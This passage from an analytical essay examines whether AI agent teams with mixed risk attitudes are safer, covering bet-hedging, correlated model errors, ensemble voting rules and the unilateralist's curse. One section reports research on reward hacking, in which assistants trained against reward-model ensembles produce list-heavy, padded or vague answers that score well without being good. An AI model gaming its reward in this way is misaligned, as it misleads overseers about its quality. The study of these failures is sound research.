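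That inconsistency can cost the owner money for certain. Suppose the cautious agent from the first example (a = 0.01) must choose between an even chance of $100 and a sure $40, while the bold agent (a = −0.01) must choose between a separate even chance of $100 and a sure $60. The cautious agent values its gamble at $38 and takes the $40. The bold agent values its gamble at $62 and turns down the $60. Their owner ends up with $40 or $140, at even odds. Had each agent done the opposite, the owner would have had $60 or $160 at the same odds, which is $20 more in either case.

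Two agents with the same attitude can't make this mistake, because an agent that prefers the gamble to $60 also prefers it to $40. Two neutral agents would have gambled on the first offer and taken the $60 on the second, and two cautious ones would have collected a sure $100. When agents make separate decisions for one owner, the first effect of differing attitudes is waste rather than safety.

An agent that manages its own account over time comes closer to bearing risk, because today's loss reduces what it can do tomorrow.

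### Bet-hedging

Some annual plants leave part of their seed in the ground without germinating. Cohen argued in 1966 that this means fewer plants sprout in an average year, but one terrible year cannot wipe out the whole line. Biologists call this bet-hedging, which *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* defines as giving up some average success for a higher geometric mean. The geometric mean matters because populations multiply from one generation to the next, so a bad year shrinks the population in every later year as well.

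Kelly had already worked out the same logic for gamblers in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956). A gambler who wins even-money bets 60% of the time maximises average wealth by staking everything every time, but is certain to go broke if the game continues indefinitely. Staking 20% of current wealth on each bet is the best policy in the long run, and makes capital grow by about 2% per bet.

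Now suppose bold agents multiply their resources by 3 in good periods and by 0.1 in bad ones, while cautious agents multiply theirs by 1.1 in both. Good and bad periods are equally likely, all agents face the same kind of period at the same time, and nobody can predict which comes next. If bold agents hold a fraction f of the resources, the team's total grows by a factor of 1.1 + 1.9f in a good period and 1.1 − f in a bad one. Over many periods about half will be good, so the long-run growth factor per period is the square root of the product of these two factors.

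| Share in bold hands | Good period | Bad period | Average | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| A quarter | 1.58 | 0.85 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| Half | 2.05 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| All | 3.00 | 0.10 | 1.55 | 0.55 |

The all-bold team has the highest average return but the lowest long-run growth. After ten good periods and ten bad ones, its $100 has shrunk to a fraction of a cent. The all-cautious team has $673, and the team whose bold agents manage a quarter of the money has about $1,850. The mixed team outgrows both uniform teams, which is the best theoretical case for mixing risk attitudes.

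Most of the improvement still comes from caution. Replacing an all-bold team with an all-cautious one raises long-run growth from 0.55 to 1.10, and adding the bold quarter raises it by another 0.06. If safety means fewer losses, the all-cautious team is also safer than the mixed one. It never loses anything, whereas the mixed team loses 15% in every bad period and has about a 5% chance of being below its starting point after ten periods.

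The agents also have to face the same good and bad periods. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* notes that bet-hedging is not favoured when individuals experience different conditions, because their good and bad luck averages out. If a thousand bold agents had good and bad periods independently of each other and pooled their results, the pool would grow by a factor of about 1.55 each period, and caution would bring no benefit. The theory fits teams much better when all their agents face the same market crash or software change.

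The geometric mean also matters only when gains and losses compound. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should maximise his average payoff each week. Many AI agents are in a similar position because they get a new budget for each task and carry over only a record of what they did. The geometric mean is irrelevant for them unless a loss lasts beyond the task, such as a deleted database.

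Even where it applies, the geometric mean is an imperfect guide to survival. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) simulates populations that divide their offspring between two habitats. One habitat multiplies them by 1.2 in two years out of three and by 0.7 in the third, and the other by a steady 0.98. The steady habitat alone leads to slow extinction, and the geometric mean is highest with about 85% of offspring in the riskier one. But the division that gave the best chance of survival depended on how many generations were counted. In another test, populations with identical geometric means had different survival rates. A designer who mainly wants to avoid ruin therefore can't find the right mix by maximizing the geometric mean.

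### One agent could split its resources

One objection to using bet-hedging as an argument for mixed teams is that it requires a variety of actions, which a single risk attitude can supply. One agent could put a quarter of its resources into the risky activity and the rest into the safe one, and get the same growth of 1.16. Kelly's gambler does this by holding back part of the stake. The rule behind the choice, maximising the average logarithm of wealth, is itself a cautious attitude. If every member of a team followed it, each would put about 26% at risk, and the team would do as well as the best possible mix.

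Biology offers less support for a mix of fixed types than it first seems. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes bet-hedging as one genotype producing varied individuals, rather than a mixture of genotypes, though it adds that the two are hard to tell apart in the field. The closest AI equivalent would be identical agents that each choose at random, each time, whether to be bold.

Defenders of the mix can reply that it needs no central allocator. Splitting resources centrally requires someone who can see all of them, whereas agents with different attitudes produce a split by following their own rules. A mix also works when a choice is indivisible, as when an agent must either install an update or leave it alone. In small teams, assigning the roles in advance also gives higher long-run growth than randomising them. If four identical agents each had a 25% chance of being bold in any period,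 they would sometimes all be cautious and occasionally all be bold, and their long-run growth would be only 1.11, even if they shared their resources equally after every period. Designating one of the four as the bold agent keeps it at 1.16.

This is a real advantage, but the figure of 1.16 depends on the bold agents starting every period with a quarter of the resources. If the agents keep their own winnings, that share drifts. After three good periods in a row, the bold agents hold 87% of the total, and the next bad period destroys 77% of the team's resources. After ten good periods and ten bad ones, the bold agents have almost nothing left and the team has $505, less than the all-cautious team's $673. So something has to reset the budgets every period. A short script could do this without forecasting anything, but it would still be a central allocator.

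The designer also has to choose the bold share, and the right choice depends on how often good periods come. If good and bad periods are equally likely, any bold share up to 52% beats the all-cautious team, which leaves plenty of room for error. But if good periods make up less than 42% of the total, a team with a bold share of 25% grows more slowly than the all-cautious one. Bet-hedging protects a team when its designer knows how often bad periods come but can't tell when the next one will be. A distribution shift can change how often they come, and the existing mix may then be too bold.

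## Whether ensemble members fail on different cases

In the bet-hedging examples, outside conditions caused the good and bad periods. Agents also fail because they misjudge cases, and mixing agents helps with this only if they misjudge different cases. Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem for decades in ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models into one. The members of these ensembles, like Li's stock-return models, differ in random seed, training data, architecture or developer, but never in risk attitude alone.

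### Average error minus disagreement

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much disagreement helps an ensemble that averages its members' estimates. If the error on a case is the squared distance from the true answer, then

ensemble error = average member error − disagreement

Disagreement here is the average squared difference between each member's estimate and the ensemble's estimate, which is the members' average. Each member's error is its difference from the ensemble's estimate plus the ensemble's error. When you square and average the members' errors, the cross terms cancel because the members' differences from their average add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the ensemble's squared error plus the disagreement.

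Suppose an action has a 20% chance of causing harm, and three agents estimate that chance. The errors below are in squared percentage points.

| Estimates | Ensemble's estimate | Average member error | Disagreement | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 30% | 15% | 142 | 117 | 25 |
| 5%, 10%, 60% | 25% | 642 | 617 | 25 |
| 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 361 | 0 | 361 |

The members of the second ensemble disagree five times as much as those of the first, but the ensemble is no more accurate because its third member raised average error as much as it raised disagreement. More disagreement helps only if the members' average error rises by less.

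A designer can measure disagreement without knowing the true answers, and large disagreement is a warning sign. The ensemble's error can't be negative, so the average member's error must be at least as large as the disagreement. But agreement doesn't show that the members are accurate, since the three agents who all say 1% agree perfectly and form the worst ensemble in the table.

Krogh and Vedelsby also tried to create disagreement by training five small networks on 200 examples and holding back a different 40 from each. The ensemble did about as well as one whose members had used all 200. In other set-ups, holding back examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

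### A shared mistake and a stricter threshold

Agents that differ only in risk attitude all make the same error about the odds, as with the $45 offer, so they belong in the table's last row.

For example, a clean-up script might save its owner $100 if it works and cost $1,000 if it deletes the wrong files. Four agents estimate the chance of that accident at 1%, but it is actually 20%. Under the exponential formula, each agent's risk attitude determines the highest chance of an accident it will accept.

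| Agent | a | Highest chance it accepts | Decision when it believes 1% | Decision if it knew 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | −0.001 | 14% | runs the script | refuses |
| Neutral | 0 | 9% | runs the script | refuses |
| Mildly cautious | 0.001 | 5% | runs the script | refuses |
| Very cautious | 0.01 | 0.003% | refuses | refuses |

The very cautious agent is right to refuse, but it hasn't noticed the danger. It refuses any risk above about 1 in 35,000, so it would also refuse a script 200 times safer than this one.

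The earnings lost to extreme caution add up over many decisions. Suppose 100 scripts each appear to have a 1% chance of causing an accident, but ten of them actually have a 20% chance. A neutral agent runs all 100, and on average earns $6,810 and causes 2.9 accidents. A very cautious agent runs none, so it causes no accidents and earns nothing. A neutral agent with better information recognizes the ten dangerous scripts and refuses only those, and on average earns $8,010 and causes 0.9 accidents. An owner who cares only about accidents should still prefer the very cautious agent.

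Agents with different risk attitudes fail on different cases in one sense, since cautious agents refuse safe scripts and bold agents run dangerous ones. But if they work from the same estimates, every bolder agent would run any script that a more cautious one runs. All the members therefore run a dangerous script whenever the most cautious one does, so the team's co-failure rate on dangerous scripts equals that member's own failure rate, and adding bolder members cannot lower it.

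A different prior changes an agent's risk estimates, but that doesn't always help. If a pessimistic agent multiplies every estimate by ten, it behaves like an agent with a stricter threshold and is no better at telling a dangerous script from a safe one. For members to fail on different cases in a useful way, they need to have different information about particular cases, which usually requires different training data or a different way of learning from it.

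In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish two reasons why models trained on the same dataset might all fail on the same case. The first is that the data contain nothing about it. If one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a rare but qualified group, a random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on the sample may then reject the group's members. Training more models on the same sample does not fix this, but a sample of 5,000 cuts the chance to 0.7%. The second reason is that a model can fail because of randomness in its training, even when the data are adequate. In that case, retraining with a new seed can help a lot. Changing a model's risk attitude neither adds the missing data nor retrains the model.

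### Forcing networks to disagree

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that usually share the same architecture and training data, and differ only through the randomness of training. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed them for estimating uncertainty reliably, including on data unlike the training data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared them with other methods under distribution shift. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, but as the shift grew, every method became less accurate and its uncertainty estimates became less reliable. So even accidental differences between members give some protection when conditions change, but not enough to keep an ensemble reliable when the change is large.

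Deliberately making ensemble members differ can help or harm the ensemble, depending on the size of the networks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on nearly 600 ensembles by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised disagreement. Rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but worsened ensembles of the larger networks people normally use. For those larger networks, penalising disagreement was often harmless and occasionally helped.

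Their explanation follows from the decomposition, which also holds for the usual measures of classification error. A large network is confident and correct on most cases. When every member is right, members can disagree only if at least one member's prediction gets worse. The training term therefore worsens predictions on all the easy cases in exchange for some improvement on the few hard ones.

Some kinds of variety do not have this drawback. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 separately trained networks. Mixing architectures improved the ensembles slightly. Using more powerful networks improved them much more, even though powerful networks disagree less.

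Making a good agent bold for the sake of variety is more like the first experiment than the second. The bold agent now makes worse choices by the owner's standards, so the change is worthwhile only if the benefit of its disagreement with the other agents makes up for those choices.

### Reward models and the lowest score

A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Developers train language models to get high scores from it. During training, the language model's answers drift away from those the reward model learned from. Some score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward models are therefore a useful test of whether ensemble members fail on different cases, because training causes this distribution shift and also steers the language model towards answers the reward model overrates.

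Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data. They diverged on new outputs, and more so if they came from different initial training runs. Two reward models from different runs ranked a different answer highest out of 16 more than half the time.

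Ensembles also performed better when their members differed from the start of training. The researchers generated many summaries of Reddit posts and kept the highest-scoring ones. With a single reward model doing the scoring, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary higher than the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% with one whose members differed from the start of training.

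*UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways earlier researchers combined the scores: averaging them, taking the lowest, and weighting them by uncertainty. Taking the lowest score resembles deferring to the most cautious member, because an answer scores well only if every member rates it highly. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the lowest score worked slightly better than averaging for small reward models on the Reddit task but worse overall.

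No way of combining scores removed the mistakes that all the members shared. When the researchers trained an assistant against an ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, except when the aim was factual accuracy. Those summaries became short and left out numbers, because a summary that states little is rarely wrong. Every member of the ensemble gave these outputs high scores, so even the lowest score was too high.

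Errors that all members share are hard to fix from inside the ensemble. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias still settles on a stable target, but that the target contains the bias. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If three reward models all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and all three may overrate it by five points. Telling these cases apart requires checking against an outside source.

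Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges' scores to pick one of 32 candidate answers to each of 120 school maths problems. Choosing the candidate with the best average score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time, and choosing the one whose lowest score was best did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within chance. Most problems had no correct candidate because the model that wrote the answers was so weak. Using five judges instead of one made more difference, raising accuracy by about three percentage points.

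### Language models that err together

Most agents today run on language models, and researchers have measured in several ways how much these models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong on one set of four-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so choosing the best model from each provider may give a designer less variety than expected.

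This measure shows whether models make the same mistake, but not how often they fail together. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring that by simulating hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

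Studies of language models as judges suggest that copies of one model are the most likely to fail on the same cases. If members' errors have an average correlation of r, then k members are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones, which is another form of the diversification formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 50 cases, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. The average correlation between different models was 0.24, but two versions of one model that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39.

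A cautious agent and a bold agent have even more in common if they are the same model given different instructions, because they share every weight. These results give no reason to expect their factual errors to be less correlated than those of two separately trained versions.

Forecasting errors are much more strongly correlated, but these correlations need careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise.

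Here an error is the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Both models' errors include the same outcome, which raises the correlation between them even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters independently pick numbers between 0% and 100% at random. If half of the events happen, the variance of the outcome is 1/4 and the variance of each guess is 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. This is within the range that Spiro found. All three models also overestimated how often events happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

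Models also agreed on actions in a trading record from 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls on 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. On days when all three made a call on the same stock, the calls were all "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. DeepSeek looked more cautious, with "sell" making up 27% of its calls, compared with 2% of Claude's. But a policy that followed DeepSeek's sell calls did no detectably better than one that sold at random on the same dates. This is consistent with DeepSeek having a stricter threshold but no better information, though the record covers only one market and one sell-off, so it can't rule out that DeepSeek has special insight.

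### When every model is wrong

Mixing risk attitudes is supposed to ensure that at least one member chooses well, so the way to test it is to measure the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every member is wrong. Correlations between pairs of members aren't enough to determine this rate. For example, suppose two teams of three agents answer the same 100 questions.

| Number of questions | Team A | Team B |
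|---|---|---|
| All three right | 55 | 50 |
| Exactly one wrong | 30 | 45 |
| Exactly two wrong | 15 | 0 |
| All three wrong | 0 | 5 |

With the errors spread evenly, each agent in both teams is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on five. Every pairwise correlation is therefore the same, at 0.06. Yet Team A always has a member with the right answer, and Team B has none on five questions. (A majority vote would nevertheless do better with Team B, which shows how much depends on the way a team uses its members.)

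In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same question. On a set of 330 competition maths problems, all 67 were wrong on 17, or 5.2%, so no vote or other rule that picks one of the models' answers could have scored more than 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all 67 would be wrong on 2.3% of the problems.

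The gap grows with the number of models. Suppose 5% of questions defeat everyone, and on the rest each model errs independently 20% of the time. Then the co-failure rate for m models is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^m

Two models fail together on 8.8% of questions and ten on barely more than 5%, and adding more models never brings the rate below 5%. A statistical model based on pairs spreads the same correlation smoothly over all the questions, so the rate it predicts keeps falling towards zero as models are added. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, had used a pairwise model of this type and reported that it captured real models' errors well. They were already pessimistic about large ensembles, since by their formula even an unlimited number of models that are each right 80% of the time would still err on about 12% of questions if the underlying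 correlation were 0.5. Chen's results suggest that whole groups fail together more often than such a model implies.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems. The 95% confidence interval for the co-failure rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading errors could also account for some of the 17, since a wrong answer key, or a grader that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form, would make every model look wrong. The best single model scored only 83.6%, which seems low for mid-2026 models on school-level competition problems.

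Chen also compared models' answers to 79 graduate-level science questions with and without multiple-choice options. At least one model got each question right when given options, but all of them failed on the same ten questions when they had to write their own answers. Some multiple-choice successes are lucky guesses, and in a large group at least one model usually guesses right. Agents that write code or plan purchases rarely have a list of options to guess from, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they would all fail.

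Chen also found the trade-off in the decomposition. On a hard test, a majority vote of three models scored on average ten percentage points below the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one. This average covers all 455 ways of choosing three models from a group of 15. When the models were about equally accurate, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points.

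### How much agreement is too much

Models can fail together without sharing a particular weakness, because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose two unrelated models each get 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model is right half the time, so a researcher who looks only at overall accuracy would expect both to be wrong on 25% of questions, but both are wrong on 41%.

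*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the data that Kim and colleagues had used, adjusting for each question's difficulty. The adjustment removed much of the excess correlation between models and made it slightly negative for some pairs. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

This does not prove that the models' errors are independent, because researchers have to infer a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors appeared almost unrelated, because any question those models all got wrong counted as hard. Adding other companies' models revealed the similarity. In the larger and more varied of the two datasets, models also clustered by origin in a way that differences in subject knowledge did not explain. The researchers take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

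The choice of baseline affects the explanation for joint failures but not their number. An owner whose agents all approve the same bad trade loses the money whether the trade was unusually hard to judge or the agents had learned the same mistake. The remedy does depend on the explanation, because different training data could correct a shared mistake, while a case too hard for all current models needs a better model, a human check or a decision not to act.

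Cautious agents have an advantage over the models in these tests because they can decline to act. If no model knows the answer to a maths question, every model is marked wrong, but a team can still decline to run a script that all its members have misjudged. Caution could also improve an agent's judgment if it leads the agent to open more files or run an extra test before deciding, and so learn something the bold agent does not. Designers can check for this by asking each agent to estimate the chance of harm before it chooses, much as Sun and colleagues had models rate the danger. If the cautious and bold agents give the same estimates, the instructions have changed only their thresholds, and all of them will accept any danger that looks small enough to the most cautious agent.

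## How the team's decision rule changes the result

A cautious agent may refuse to run a dangerous script, but whether that protects the owner depends on the team's decision rule. The rule can let any member act alone, follow the majority, or give every member a veto.

### Three agents and one harmful action

Suppose an action is worth −1 to the owner. Three agents each estimate its value, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. An agent favours the action if its estimate is above its threshold. A bold agent with a threshold of −1 favours it 50% of the time, a neutral agent with a threshold of 0 does so 16% of the time, and a cautious agent with a threshold of +1 does so 2.3% of the time.

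The mixed team has one agent of each kind. In the table, the first figure is a team's chance of taking the harmful action, and the second is its chance of taking a good action worth +1.

| Decision rule | Mixed team | Neutral team | Cautious team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent may act | 59% / 99.8% | 40% / 99.6% | 7% / 87.5% |
| Majority | 9.1% / 91% | 6.8% / 93% | 0.2% / 50% |
| All must agree | 0.2% / 41% | 0.4% / 60% | 0.001% / 12.5% |

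Under majority vote, the mixed team approves the harmful action more often than the neutral team and the good action less often, so it does worse however harm is weighed against missed gains. Lowering one agent's threshold from 0 to −1 raises its chance of backing the harmful action by 34 percentage points, while raising another's from 0 to +1 lowers that agent's chance by only 14. The cautious agent does the same damage on the good action by voting no too often.

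If good and harmful actions are equally common and matter equally, weighting the agents' votes does no better than a simple majority. A yes from the cautious agent is stronger evidence than a yes from the bold one, so a designer who knew their thresholds could give it more weight, but even the best weighting leads to the same decision as a simple majority in every case.

Under unanimity, the mixed team has half the neutral team's chance of causing harm, but a uniform team can do better. Three agents with a threshold of 0.17 would take the harmful action as rarely as the mixed team does, and they would take the good action 51% of the time, compared with the mixed team's 41%. In *Some properties of optimal thresholds in decentralized detection*, Irving and Tsitsiklis (1992) proved a related result for two sensors that report to a central decision-maker. If the sensors' errors are independent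 and normally distributed, the designer loses nothing by giving both the same rule.

With other kinds of evidence, different thresholds can work better than identical ones. *Decentralized Detection with Many Sensors* (Sanjari, Saldi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to two monitors watching separate warning lights. In safe conditions, each light is green 80% of the time and amber 20%. In dangerous conditions, it is green, amber or red with equal chance. An alert monitor reports danger on amber or red, a relaxed one only on red, and the team declares danger if either monitor reports it. When safe and dangerous conditions are equally common, a team with one monitor of each kind is wrong 21.1% of the time, compared with 22.2% for two relaxed monitors and 23.6% for two alert ones.

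The relaxed monitor improves the pair even though, working alone, it errs 33% of the time and the alert one 27%. Tsitsiklis warns in *Decentralized Detection*, a review of the field, that the reports that help a team most can be very poor individual judgments. The mixed pair probably does better here because the lights have only three colours, so the monitors can't share an intermediate threshold.

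The advantage fades as teams grow. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that when very many sensors send yes-or-no reports about two possible conditions, they can all use the same rule with essentially no loss. With three possible conditions, such as normal operation, a fault and an attack, the best arrangement may need up to three groups of sensors, each with its own rule.

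### When the agents share their evidence

Now suppose all three agents see the same noisy estimate. The mixed team then behaves like one of its members, and the decision rule determines which one. If any member may act alone, the bold agent decides, and the team takes the harmful action 50% of the time. Under majority vote, the neutral agent decides, and the rate is 16%. Under a veto, the cautious agent decides, and the rate is 2.3%, the same as for a team of three cautious agents.

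Teams built on language models probably fall between these two cases, because the agents' errors overlap without being identical. Discussion can increase the overlap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a conformity bias in models trained to be agreeable, which leads agents in a group to move towards an apparent consensus instead of checking for themselves. A designer who wants three separate judgments should therefore collect the votes before the agents read each other's answers.

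A distribution shift can also mislead every agent in the same direction. If all the estimates are 2 points too high, the action worth −1 looks like one worth +1, so the second figures in the table give the chance of taking it. Under majority vote, the mixed team takes the harmful action 91% of the time and the neutral team 93%. The mixed team does slightly better because its vote depends less on the evidence. But when the evidence is sound, it does worse by the same two percentage points, so it would be the better choice only if the evidence pointed the wrong way more than half the time, and in that case the owner would do better not to consult the agents at all.

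A team could instead act only if all its members agree to, drop the action only if they all decline, and refer every other case to a person. If the agents' errors are independent, the mixed team makes the wrong decision 0.2% of the time and refers 59% of cases, while the neutral team is wrong 0.4% of the time and refers 40%. Four neutral agents would be wrong only 0.06% of the time and refer 50% of cases.

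When all the agents share one estimate, a team with mixed risk attitudes does better than three risk-neutral copies. The copies never disagree, so they refer no cases to the owner and are wrong 16% of the time. The mixed team refers 48% of cases and makes a wrong decision without referring it only 2.3% of the time. However, a single agent that reported its estimate instead of a yes or no would let the owner apply the same cut-offs as the mixed team. Referring about half of all decisions may also be impractical, because *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists as a separate risk that agents may act faster than people can review them.

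The goal of having at least one member be right can also be expressed as a larger penalty for joint mistakes. Tsitsiklis discusses a formula for two agents in which one mistake has a penalty of 1 and a joint mistake has a penalty of k, where k is greater than 2. In the running example, two neutral agents are both wrong 2.5% of the time, while a cautious and a bold agent are both wrong 1.1% of the time. But the mixed pair makes more mistakes overall, averaging 0.52 per decision instead of 0.32. With these thresholds, the mixed pair has the lower average penalty only if a joint mistake is more than about 17 times as bad as a single one. That could be true where a person checks every disagreement, because a mistake then does serious damage only when both agents make it.

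### Putting the caution in the rule

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared organisations in which two people review each project. If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, the project goes ahead with probability p(2 − p) when one approval is enough, and p² when it needs both. Requiring only one approval lets through more bad projects but turns away fewer good ones.

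They choose between the rules by looking at the projects on which the reviewers disagree. The organisation should accept a single approval if those projects are worth doing on average, and require both if they are not. In the running example, two neutral agents disagree on 27% of good actions and 27% of harmful ones. If good and harmful actions are equally common, the owner should therefore require both approvals when the loss from a harmful action is larger than the gain from a good one.

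This means a designer can make a team more cautious without changing any agent's attitude. Three neutral agents that must all agree take the harmful action 0.4% of the time and the good one 60% of the time. Three cautious agents voting by majority have similar rates, 0.2% and 50%. Either way, the team avoids more harmful actions but also misses more good ones. *Committees hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) makes the same point about committees of a fixed size, where requiring more members to agree reduces bad approvals only by rejecting more good projects.

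Sah and Stiglitz also show that an organisation of fallible members could screen projects perfectly by combining enough panels in layers. Each panel would approve a project only if all its members did, and the project would move on if any one panel approved it. In their model, the obstacle is the cost of so many reviews. Using copies of one language model creates another obstacle, because the calculation assumes that members' errors are independent.

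### The unilateralist's curse

When any member may act, even a team of careful agents takes too many harmful actions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem and modelled it. N agents want to take an action only if it serves the common good, and each estimates its true value V with an independent error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, then for a harmful action

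P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V)^N

For an action worth −1 and the errors in the running example, F(1) is 0.84. One agent takes the action 16% of the time, a group of two 29%, a group of three 40% and a group of four about 50%. The chance approaches certainty as the group grows.

The highest estimate decides, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high, even when, as here, no agent is bold, biased or selfish. The winner of an auction has often overvalued the item for the same reason. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, and it took only one who thought it would do little harm. Replacing a neutral agent with a bold one makes the problem worse, because the bold agent acts on bad prospects even when its estimate is accurate.

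One remedy is for every agent to raise its threshold. An agent's choice matters only when all the others decline, so it should estimate the action's value on the assumption that every other agent found it less attractive. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best shared threshold for agents whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, when the actions' true values vary around zero with the same standard deviation. It is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 0.82 for three, and three agents with that threshold would take the harmful action 10% of the time and the good one 92%, even though each could act alone. Raising the threshold corrects for the number of agents, and a risk-neutral agent should do it too.

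Vetoes create the opposite problem. The team rejects too many good actions, because a single refusal is enough to block one. Three neutral agents with vetoes block 40% of actions worth +1. To correct for this, each agent should lower its threshold to about −0.82 instead of raising it. Giving a veto to a cautious agent, whose threshold is higher than neutral, makes sense only if the owner minds harm much more than missed gains.

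The agents do better still by pooling their evidence. If the three agents average their estimates and act when the average is above zero, they take the harmful action 4.2% of the time and the good one 96% of the time, both better than the neutral team's majority vote. The team then needs only one threshold, and its members' different risk attitudes no longer matter. Where pooling is impractical, Bostrom and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote, which in effect uses the middle estimate, or letting one arbitrary member decide.

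The main objection to the argument is that much progress has come from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good by offsetting excessive deference to authority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ideas still hold people back, so a general rule against acting alone would slow progress further.

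These restraints mostly apply to humans. A software agent with permission to delete files doesn't fear prison or losing its friends, so the historical record is little help in judging how much restraint it needs. One commenter on the essay suggests a more useful rule for AI teams, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", meaning that people should form their own views but combine them before taking important actions.

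*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often already manage the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should still pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch dangers. The curse matters more for rare disasters, new technologies and poorly regulated areas. By the same reasoning, an agent can be bold in proposing code if others will test it before anyone uses it. The agent should be much more cautious about sending money or data to another organisation, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that the sender cannot reverse the transfer alone.

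Rivalry can also lead a cautious agent to act early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers racing to build advanced AI and finds that a developer who fears disaster more may act sooner if it considers itself safer than its rival. A cautious agent could likewise move first to prevent a bold teammate from making the decision, if that teammate is free to act alone. Requiring joint approval removes that incentive.

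### When differences between agents pay

The examples so far concern thresholds. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* gives a more general test for teams whose members divide their effort among several tasks. An inner aggregator, T, turns the agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task. An outer aggregator, U, then combines the scores for all M tasks into the team's reward:

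R = U(T(efforts on task 1), …, T(efforts on task M))

The gain from diversity is the difference between the best possible reward and the best reward agents can earn when they all divide their effort the same way.

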